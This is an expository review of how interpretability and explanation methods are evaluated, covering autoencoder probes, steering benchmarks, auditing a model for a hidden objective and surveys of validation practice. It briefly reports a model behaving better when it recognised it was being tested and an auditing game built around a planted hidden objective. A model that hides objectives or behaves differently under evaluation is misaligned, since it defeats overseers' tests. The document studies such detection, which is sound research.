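Any benefit must therefore come from the limits of real people. An explanation can help them without adding information, just as working out the product of two long numbers helps people who can't do it in their heads. Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of limited decision-maker who can benefit. The first takes in the features imprecisely, like an officer who skims a long file, and finds the explanation easier to use than the file. The second has correct beliefs but sometimes chooses the worse action, perhaps in haste. An explanation can help her judge whether the model's prediction is right, for example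 by showing whether the model relied on the same entries she would have.

Somebody who knows nothing about how files or predictions relate to repayment can't make that comparison. An explanation would have to give her information about the outcome directly, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the paper, Jessica Hullman finds it ironic that many researchers don't count such probabilities as explanations.

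### Deciding on a biopsy

In one of the paper's use cases, a doctor looks at a chest X-ray and decides whether to order a biopsy. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for a biopsy on a healthy patient and 0.5 for no biopsy. An ideal doctor therefore orders a biopsy when the probability of disease is above one half.

Guo and colleagues estimated the probabilities from a public collection of hospital records, using blood tests to determine which patients had heart problems. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score an ideal doctor would get without seeing the X-rays, which left room for an explanation to help. They then calculated how much information each of four explanations would give an ideal doctor who saw nothing else. Showing the most similar past patients gave more information than LIME or SHAP, but every explanation gave far less than the X-ray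 itself.

The ideal score is hard to estimate because no two X-rays are identical, so a decision-maker who looked up each image in the records would appear to be perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar images and checking the result on patients they had held back. The resulting score is the best that those groups allow, so a good radiologist who sees details that the grouping discards could beat the "ideal" doctor. They acknowledge that the bound applies to people only if they see the same simplified information. The "human" decisions in this example also came from rules applied to radiology reports.

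Their reanalysis of a study of fake hotel reviews used real human decisions. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), while highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (95% interval 3 to 10). Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on the highlights reflecting the model, and random highlights were a fairly good explanation when measured by the accuracy of people's decisions.

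### Sparse autoencoders as classifiers

Researchers who study language models often test whether an interpretability method can perform a useful task without a human decision-maker. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests sparse autoencoders on probing, a task that should suit them. If an autoencoder separates a model's activations into meaningful concepts, a probe built on a few of its features should need less data and handle misleading data better than a probe built on the raw activations.

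They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, and used activations from Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

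The researchers called their comparison a "quiver of arrows". In it, a practitioner tries every method she has, picks the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on new data. They measured how well she would do with and without autoencoder probes among her options. This is fairer than trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever does best on the test data, which would give autoencoders an advantage through luck.

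With plenty of data, someone choosing a probe would pick an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option made the results slightly worse on average. The researchers then reduced the training data to as few as two examples and made one class much rarer than the other, and the option still gave no meaningful improvement. When they mislabelled up to half the training examples, an autoencoder probe did no better than logistic regression.

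The autoencoder probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature that responded to those words scored 0.99 on English sentences (0.5 is chance) but only 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was therefore too broad.

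An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to find out why. That study had used features from every word of the text instead of only the last one. When they did the same, the share of tasks on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probes a sensible way to combine information across words, and the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had depended on a weak baseline.

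Readable features helped the researchers find faults in their datasets. One feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard grammar dataset labels as correct. By a vote of three language models, a quarter of the labels they checked were wrong. Logistic regression could also identify the mislabelled sentences, but the feature classified them more accurately than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels, presumably because a single feature has less capacity to fit the errors.

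### Steering a model towards a concept

Steering a language model means changing its activations while it writes so that its text includes a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A classifier detects a concept by reading activations, whereas steering tests whether changing them has the expected effect. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on both tasks, using 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma models. The concepts came from descriptions that other researchers had generated for autoencoder features.

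The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 examples, half of which contained it. "Difference of means" subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, then steers the model by adding the result to its activations. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, learns one direction for both detecting the concept and steering. LoRA trains a small adjustment to the model's weights. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

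Another language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's request and being fluent. The overall score was their harmonic mean. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single zero makes the overall score zero, so a model can't score by repeating "bridge" endlessly. The detection score was the probability that a method ranked a text with the concept above one without it.

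| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | Not applicable |

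Prompting was by far the best way to steer the model, but it reveals nothing about how the model works. Counting words was nearly as good at detection as the best method, without using the model's activations, so a high detection score doesn't show that a method has found something about the model. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, so a direction that detects a concept may be of little use for producing it.

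The autoencoders' features may still be useful despite the poor results, because the test also depends on the features' descriptions. Choosing features with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain at least part of the autoencoders' poor results.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up this possibility. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each autoencoder feature, they looked for a tag whose posts activated the feature, while posts without the tag left it mostly inactive. They discarded rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, kept the 50 best matches, and used those features to steer Gemma-2-9B. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below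 prompting.

The improvement is real but hard to compare with the original result. Jørgensen and Hansen selected the features that best matched a tag, while Wu and colleagues had to steer towards the concepts on their list. A user who needs a particular concept may find that no feature matches it. Prompting scores also rose, which suggests that the new concepts were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the gap between features and prompting mostly closed on the rating for including the concept, so easier concepts can't fully explain the improvement. They don't recommend the method for products, because they regard steering as controlled damage to the model, but they value it as a check on feature descriptions. If amplifying a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the match between label and feature is more than a coincidence in one dataset.

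### Auditing a model

Finding a hidden fault is closer to what many people want from interpretability. Marks and colleagues (2025) set up an auditing game in which teams looked for a language model's hidden objective. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the state is the flaw in the training data that caused the unwanted behaviour, the action is the flaw the auditor names, and the payoff is 1 if the two match. The game has a known answer, which real audits lack. A team's success would show that someone with its skills and tools could find this objective. To attribute that success to the autoencoder, researchers would have to compare the team with equally skilled auditors who had all the same resources except the autoencoder.

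Guo and colleagues ran a much simpler audit inspired by this game. They trained one small model on toxic internet comments and another on harmless ones. The auditor saw a prompt and the text one model had generated from it, and had to identify the model. In some conditions she also saw descriptions of the one to five most important autoencoder features.

Three features were enough to bring an ideal auditor within 4% of the full theoretical value. The auditor in the experiment was Qwen3-14B, a language model used in place of a person. One or two features didn't improve its accuracy, three improved it by 2 points, and five improved it by 4, with a 95% interval of 3 to 5. It therefore used only a small part of the available information. The instructions also differed depending on whether features were shown. That difference can't explain why accuracy rose with the number of features, because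 the wording was the same for one feature and for five. But longer lists may have helped for some reason other than their content. Random features would be a useful control, as random highlights were for the hotel reviews.

The proof about ideal decision-makers assumes that everyone knows which model produced the prediction, so it doesn't apply to an audit, where this is unknown. Two models can return the same text after different internal calculations, so features read from the activations may give the auditor information that isn't in the prompt or output. If an ideal auditor also had the audited model's weights, she could calculate the features herself, and they would again add nothing.

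### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Results like these contributed to a change of direction at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team would instead work directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence, and would measure progress on "proxy tasks". A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researcher that she was closer to her final goal. Three of the authors had also worked on the study of autoencoder probes.

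Nanda and colleagues use their own 2024 research on autoencoders as a warning. They managed to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, but nobody knew what a given reduction in error meant for understanding a model. They say they learned far more from concrete tasks, which showed, for example, that readable probes mostly didn't perform better on unfamiliar data. They now recommend what their post calls method minimalism, which means trying simple methods such as prompting and probes first and inventing new ones only when those fail.

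The main success story in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, apparently because the model could tell that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda concluded that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

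The example shows that a partial understanding of a model can expose a misleading test. The interpretation still needs support, because steering can damage a model, which might make it misbehave for reasons unrelated to awareness of the test. Subtracting random directions of the same size would help separate the two explanations. If random directions had little effect, the 8% would be better evidence of behaviour that the original test had missed.

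Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks the goal is still viable, and points to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and rigorously faithful. He wants a full understanding partly because it would make a network's workings much easier to figure out. A commenter on the DeepMind post objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, and would have done worse if they had pursued only work with a foreseeable benefit. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps.

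Nanda and colleagues allow for exploratory work as long as a proxy task eventually checks it, and they don't claim that the ambitious approach is useless. The remaining disagreement is about how long to wait for that check. Failure on today's tasks is weak evidence against an incomplete theory. But without such tasks, it is hard to distinguish slow progress from none, as the team found with its autoencoders. Researchers pursuing the ambitious approach can also test a circuit by intervening on the network, even if the circuit has no practical use yet.

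### What success on a task shows

A successful task test is evidence that a method helps with that task, compared with the alternatives the researchers tried. It is evidence that the explanation is faithful only if an unfaithful one would have failed, and on the hotel reviews even random highlights succeeded. Steering has a similar weakness. Amplifying the "baseball" feature may produce text about baseball even if the model doesn't use that feature when it writes about baseball on its own. To test whether the model uses it, researchers would have to suppress the feature while the model was writing about baseball without being steered to.

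A failure to improve performance on a task is also ambiguous. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a model's true concepts might give a probe only a small advantage, because logistic regression on the raw activations is already very good. They suggest testing probes on simpler models, such as those trained on board games, where researchers know the correct features.

The strongest objection to judging explanations by payoff is that people often want an explanation because they don't trust the payoff. A reader of Hullman's post imagined a loan officer who learns that the model rejected an applicant because being transgender made her job less secure. The officer might approve the loan out of fairness, which would lower the officer's score if the payoff counted only repayment. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover decisions whose payoff leaves something out. When the payoff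 is uncertain, Guo and colleagues calculate the smallest theoretic value over a range of trade-offs between the two kinds of error. That would help a bank that doesn't know how much worse a default is than a lost customer, but it doesn't correct a payoff that omits fairness.

The data used in a task test can be as misleading as the payoff. An ideal decision-maker who learned her probabilities from the pneumonia records would have made the same mistake about asthma as the rule-based model. In a task test on the same records, doctors who read the rule and rejected it would have scored worse than doctors who followed it, so the explanation would have appeared harmful. Researchers could have detected its value only with evidence from outside the records, such as what happens to asthmatic patients who don't receive intensive care.

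## What surveys show about how researchers validate explanations

Researchers can support a new explanation method with proofs, comparisons with chance, experiments on users or task tests. Several groups have surveyed the literature to find out which of these they use, and the results look contradictory. By one count, 11% of papers on explainability include a study with people, and by another, fewer than 1% do.

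### Papers at machine learning conferences

Moshkovitz and colleagues produced the higher figure. They searched the abstracts of papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences, for words such as "interpretable" and "explainability". They then used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to discard papers that were mainly about something else and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about the remaining 617. The paper gives the period as 2023–2024, but its appendix also includes ICLR 2025.

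| What the paper claims to do | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Demonstrate a concrete downstream benefit | 76% |
| Test the faithfulness of explanations | 56% |
| Focus on mathematical theory | 20% |
| Propose a new evaluation metric | 17% |
| Include a user study | 11% |
| Formally define interpretability or explainability | 11% |

Faithfulness tests are by far the most common kind of validation in the table. Formal definitions are rare, even though a fifth of the papers emphasize theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that this theory typically dealt with side issues.

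To check the language model, the researchers themselves answered 25 randomly chosen questions about the papers and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Errors matter most for rare features. If no paper included a user study but the model wrongly reported one in 12% of them, the survey would show user studies in 12% of papers. Errors that all go in one direction seem unlikely for a question as plain as whether people took part, but "formal definition" is vaguer, so the figure for it is less reliable.

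The 617 papers also include many that may not need a user study. About 19% are mainly about mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, and Moshkovitz and colleagues say their criticism isn't mainly aimed at research that seeks a scientific understanding of those workings. Half the papers are mainly about models designed to be interpretable, which may not need a faithfulness test because the explanation is the model itself. The survey therefore shows what researchers do, but not how many skipped a check they should have done.

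### How practitioners check explanations

Published papers may not reflect how people work in companies. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 people at 20 companies, several of them in banking and finance. The interviewees commonly built test cases with domain experts. At a bank, a test case might be a loan application that any experienced loan officer would approve. If the model rejected it, the developers would know something was wrong.

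These cases test the model, and people use an explanation only when they want to know why it failed. Many interviewees had tried LIME or SHAP for this purpose, but they were generally uneasy about both. One, who worked in finance, ran LIME with different random seeds and got very different results, which is the instability that statisticians complain about in estimates. SHAP was more consistent, but the interviewee wasn't sure it was good enough. Hong and colleagues recruited acquaintances and people those acquaintances suggested, so the interviews can't show how common these experiences were.

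Moshkovitz and colleagues later surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had applied explanation methods to a model. Respondents could give more than one answer. Of the respondents, 53% chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47% because it was popular. Only 29% mentioned rigorous research behind the method. They checked the correctness of their explanations as follows.

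| Check | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 44% |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 38% |
| Used a quantitative metric | 35% |
| Ran a user study | 12% |
| None, but the explanations matched expectations | 15% |
| None, and unsure whether they were correct | 9% |

Haufe and colleagues' objection to relying on expert judgement applies to the most common check, and also to relying on one's own expectations. When asked about difficulties, 44% of respondents said they hadn't known how to check an explanation's quality.

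About three-quarters nevertheless said the method had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey. They also cite Kaur and colleagues' finding that data scientists can be enthusiastic about tools they misread.

The survey also had too few respondents from industry to show much about what companies do. Only 6 of the 34 respondents worked in industry, while 24 were academics. The team had wanted to know whether useful applications were hidden in industry or in applied academic fields, a co-author explains in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026).

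### Why another survey found fewer than 1%

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a database that covers many fields of research, for their paper *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They had expected to find human validation in 30% or 40% of papers, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where they work.

They first searched for papers from the past decade with "XAI" or a phrase such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract, and found 18,254. They then kept only the 253 whose title or abstract also had a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". After reading these, they set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the other 237 had tested their explanations on people. Those 128 are 0.7% of the 18,254 papers first found.

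The calculation counts the 18,001 unread papers as having no tests on people. Some must have had them, because Suh and colleagues' filter did not search for "study" or "participant" and would have missed an abstract that reported "a user study with 40 participants". *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, the survey of 97 papers with human subjects, included both terms in its search. Pičulin and colleagues, who criticized the quality of user studies, analysed 607 papers with such studies, more than twice as many as passed the filter. If all 607 were among the 18,254, the rate would be at least 3.3%.

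Suh and colleagues correctly note that even a tenfold error would raise the rate only to 7%, but that would also bring their figure fairly close to the 11% at machine learning conferences. They didn't read the papers that don't explicitly mention humans, so they go too far when they say that fewer than 8 in every 1,000 of those papers provide human validation.

The two surveys differ in four ways that could affect the rate:

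- **Field.** Scopus includes work from engineering, medicine and other areas, where a paper may simply apply SHAP to a new dataset. Moshkovitz and colleagues looked only at papers that three selective conferences had accepted.
- **Dates.** One survey covers a decade and the other about three years. This probably matters less, since the share with user studies stayed between 9% and 11% at all six of the conferences that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, but neither survey shows the trend over the whole decade.
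- **Search terms.** Moshkovitz and colleagues asked whether each paper claimed to include a user study, however its authors described it. Suh and colleagues could find one only if the title or abstract used the right phrase.
- **Denominator.** The language model removed papers that weren't primarily about explainability before Moshkovitz and colleagues calculated any percentages. Suh and colleagues removed off-topic papers only from the 253 they read, though they estimate that removing the same fraction from the whole set would leave the rate at about 0.7%.

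The search terms are probably the main reason for the gap. If 11% of the 18,254 papers had studies with people, there would be about 2,000 such papers, and the filter would have found only one in sixteen. Reading a random sample of 300 unread papers would show whether it missed that many. If the true rate were 11%, the estimate would be accurate to within about 3.5 percentage points.

The more reliable result is that only 54% of the 237 on-topic papers tested their explanations on people, though all used language that suggested human involvement. Three people scored each paper. Some authors claimed that their method was explainable by design, and others compared its output with labels written by people, without showing anyone the explanations.

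Even among the 128 papers that passed, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many measured only satisfaction, by asking participants whether they found the output explainable or which of two explanations was better when one was obviously bad.

### Cancer imaging

Medical researchers validate explanations differently. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 that applied machine learning to medical scans and offered some kind of explanation, most often a heatmap or a feature attribution. They found that 193 of the studies (52%) had validated the explanations in some way. Of these, 104 relied on experts or users, 74 combined several approaches, 10 used quantitative metrics and 8 compared the explanations with clinical or biological knowledge. (A few studies fall into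 more than one group.)

More than 10 studies used metrics, because some of the 74 mixed studies used them too. But Fotopoulos and colleagues add that the metrics mostly measured how good the model's predictions were, which doesn't show whether a heatmap is faithful.

The experts were usually doctors who judged whether an explanation agreed with their own reasoning. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a case in which an explanation could pass this check without being useful. A saliency map may correctly highlight a breast lesion that the radiologist has already found, but not help her decide what the lesion is or what to do about it.

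The 52% may also be too high, because Fotopoulos and colleagues excluded studies that mentioned explainability only superficially and counted some expert feedback that the original researchers hadn't presented as validation of the explanations.

### Validating a metric on a task

Experts' time is expensive, so researchers will keep using automatic metrics. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose that before using a metric, researchers show that it predicts how well people do a specific task. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already recommended this kind of validation. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that properties such as sparsity and stability are not good in general, so researchers should test whether they help with each task.

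Suppose a bank wants explanations that help loan officers notice when its model is wrong. It could give officers files on which the model is known to have erred, along with explanations of varying sparsity, and count the errors they catch. If officers catch more errors with sparser explanations, developers can use sparsity to compare new methods for this task without recruiting officers each time. But they couldn't assume that sparsity also helps applicants understand how to qualify for a loan. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that a validated metric can't fully replace experiments with people.

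Baer and colleagues' experiment with line graphs came close to such a validation, and its results suggest that a metric may predict performance over only part of its range. Sample size is another difficulty, because a bank that wants to rank methods needs a sample of methods as well as officers. If it tries only five methods, the correlation between their metric scores and the officers' performance must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. The metric may also stop predicting performance once developers start designing for it, for example by shortening explanations until they omit the entry that would have revealed the error.

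Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three arguments for postponing such groundwork. One is that many current methods are too flawed to build theory on. They reply that the foundations they want are clear goals and evaluations, which would also apply to future methods. This answers the objection, since a bank can decide what its officers need before anyone has invented a good way to provide it.

Another argument is that quick, informal methods help practitioners now. They agree that such methods can help, but call it shortsighted to neglect principles that might allow larger advances later. Their surveys can't test this prediction.

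The most interesting argument comes from the history of deep learning, where working methods preceded the theory. The reply is that deep learning researchers could see their progress in rising accuracy, while explainability has no comparable measure. That lack also limits Recht's case for open competition, and it is a good reason to expect that explainability won't develop the same way. Srinivas hopes the field will eventually have its own version of ImageNet, the image-classification challenge that gave computer vision a shared measure of progress. If usefulness depends on the task, though, the field would probably need many such challenges.

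### How much depends on venue and field

The kind of validation seems to vary by field. At the machine learning conferences, 56% of papers claim to test faithfulness and 11% claim to include a user study. In cancer imaging, at most 23% of studies used any quantitative metric, while between 28% and 48% asked experts or users. Medical researchers often work with doctors, whereas machine learning researchers can test faithfulness using only a computer.

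Part of this difference comes from what the surveys counted. One survey counts a radiologist's opinion of some heatmaps as expert validation, but the other might not count it as a user study. Among Moshkovitz and colleagues' own respondents, 44% had compared explanations with expert knowledge and only 12% had run a user study, so the choice of category can change the reported share almost fourfold.

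The effect of venue is harder to assess. The three machine learning conferences barely differ in how often their papers include user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues also applied their method to 2025 papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a language processing conference, and found user studies in about 19% and 20%. But those percentages are consistent with only 5 of 26 papers at CVPR and 11 of 56 at ACL. With so few papers, the true rate at CVPR could be from about 9% to 38%, so it may be no different from the others. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more common at human-computer interaction conferences, which they left out. Suh and colleagues leave the comparison to future work.

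How often researchers validate explanations also varies widely within a field. In cancer imaging, they did so in 77% of mammography studies and 72% of ultrasound studies, but in only 45% of CT studies and 43% of MRI studies. Knowing that a paper is about cancer imaging therefore suggests that any validation probably involved doctors, but not whether the explanations were validated at all.

None of these surveys shows where researchers follow the statistical view. None of Moshkovitz and colleagues' 20 questions covers whether a paper's explanations had error bars or were compared with those of a random network, and Fotopoulos and colleagues have no category for either.
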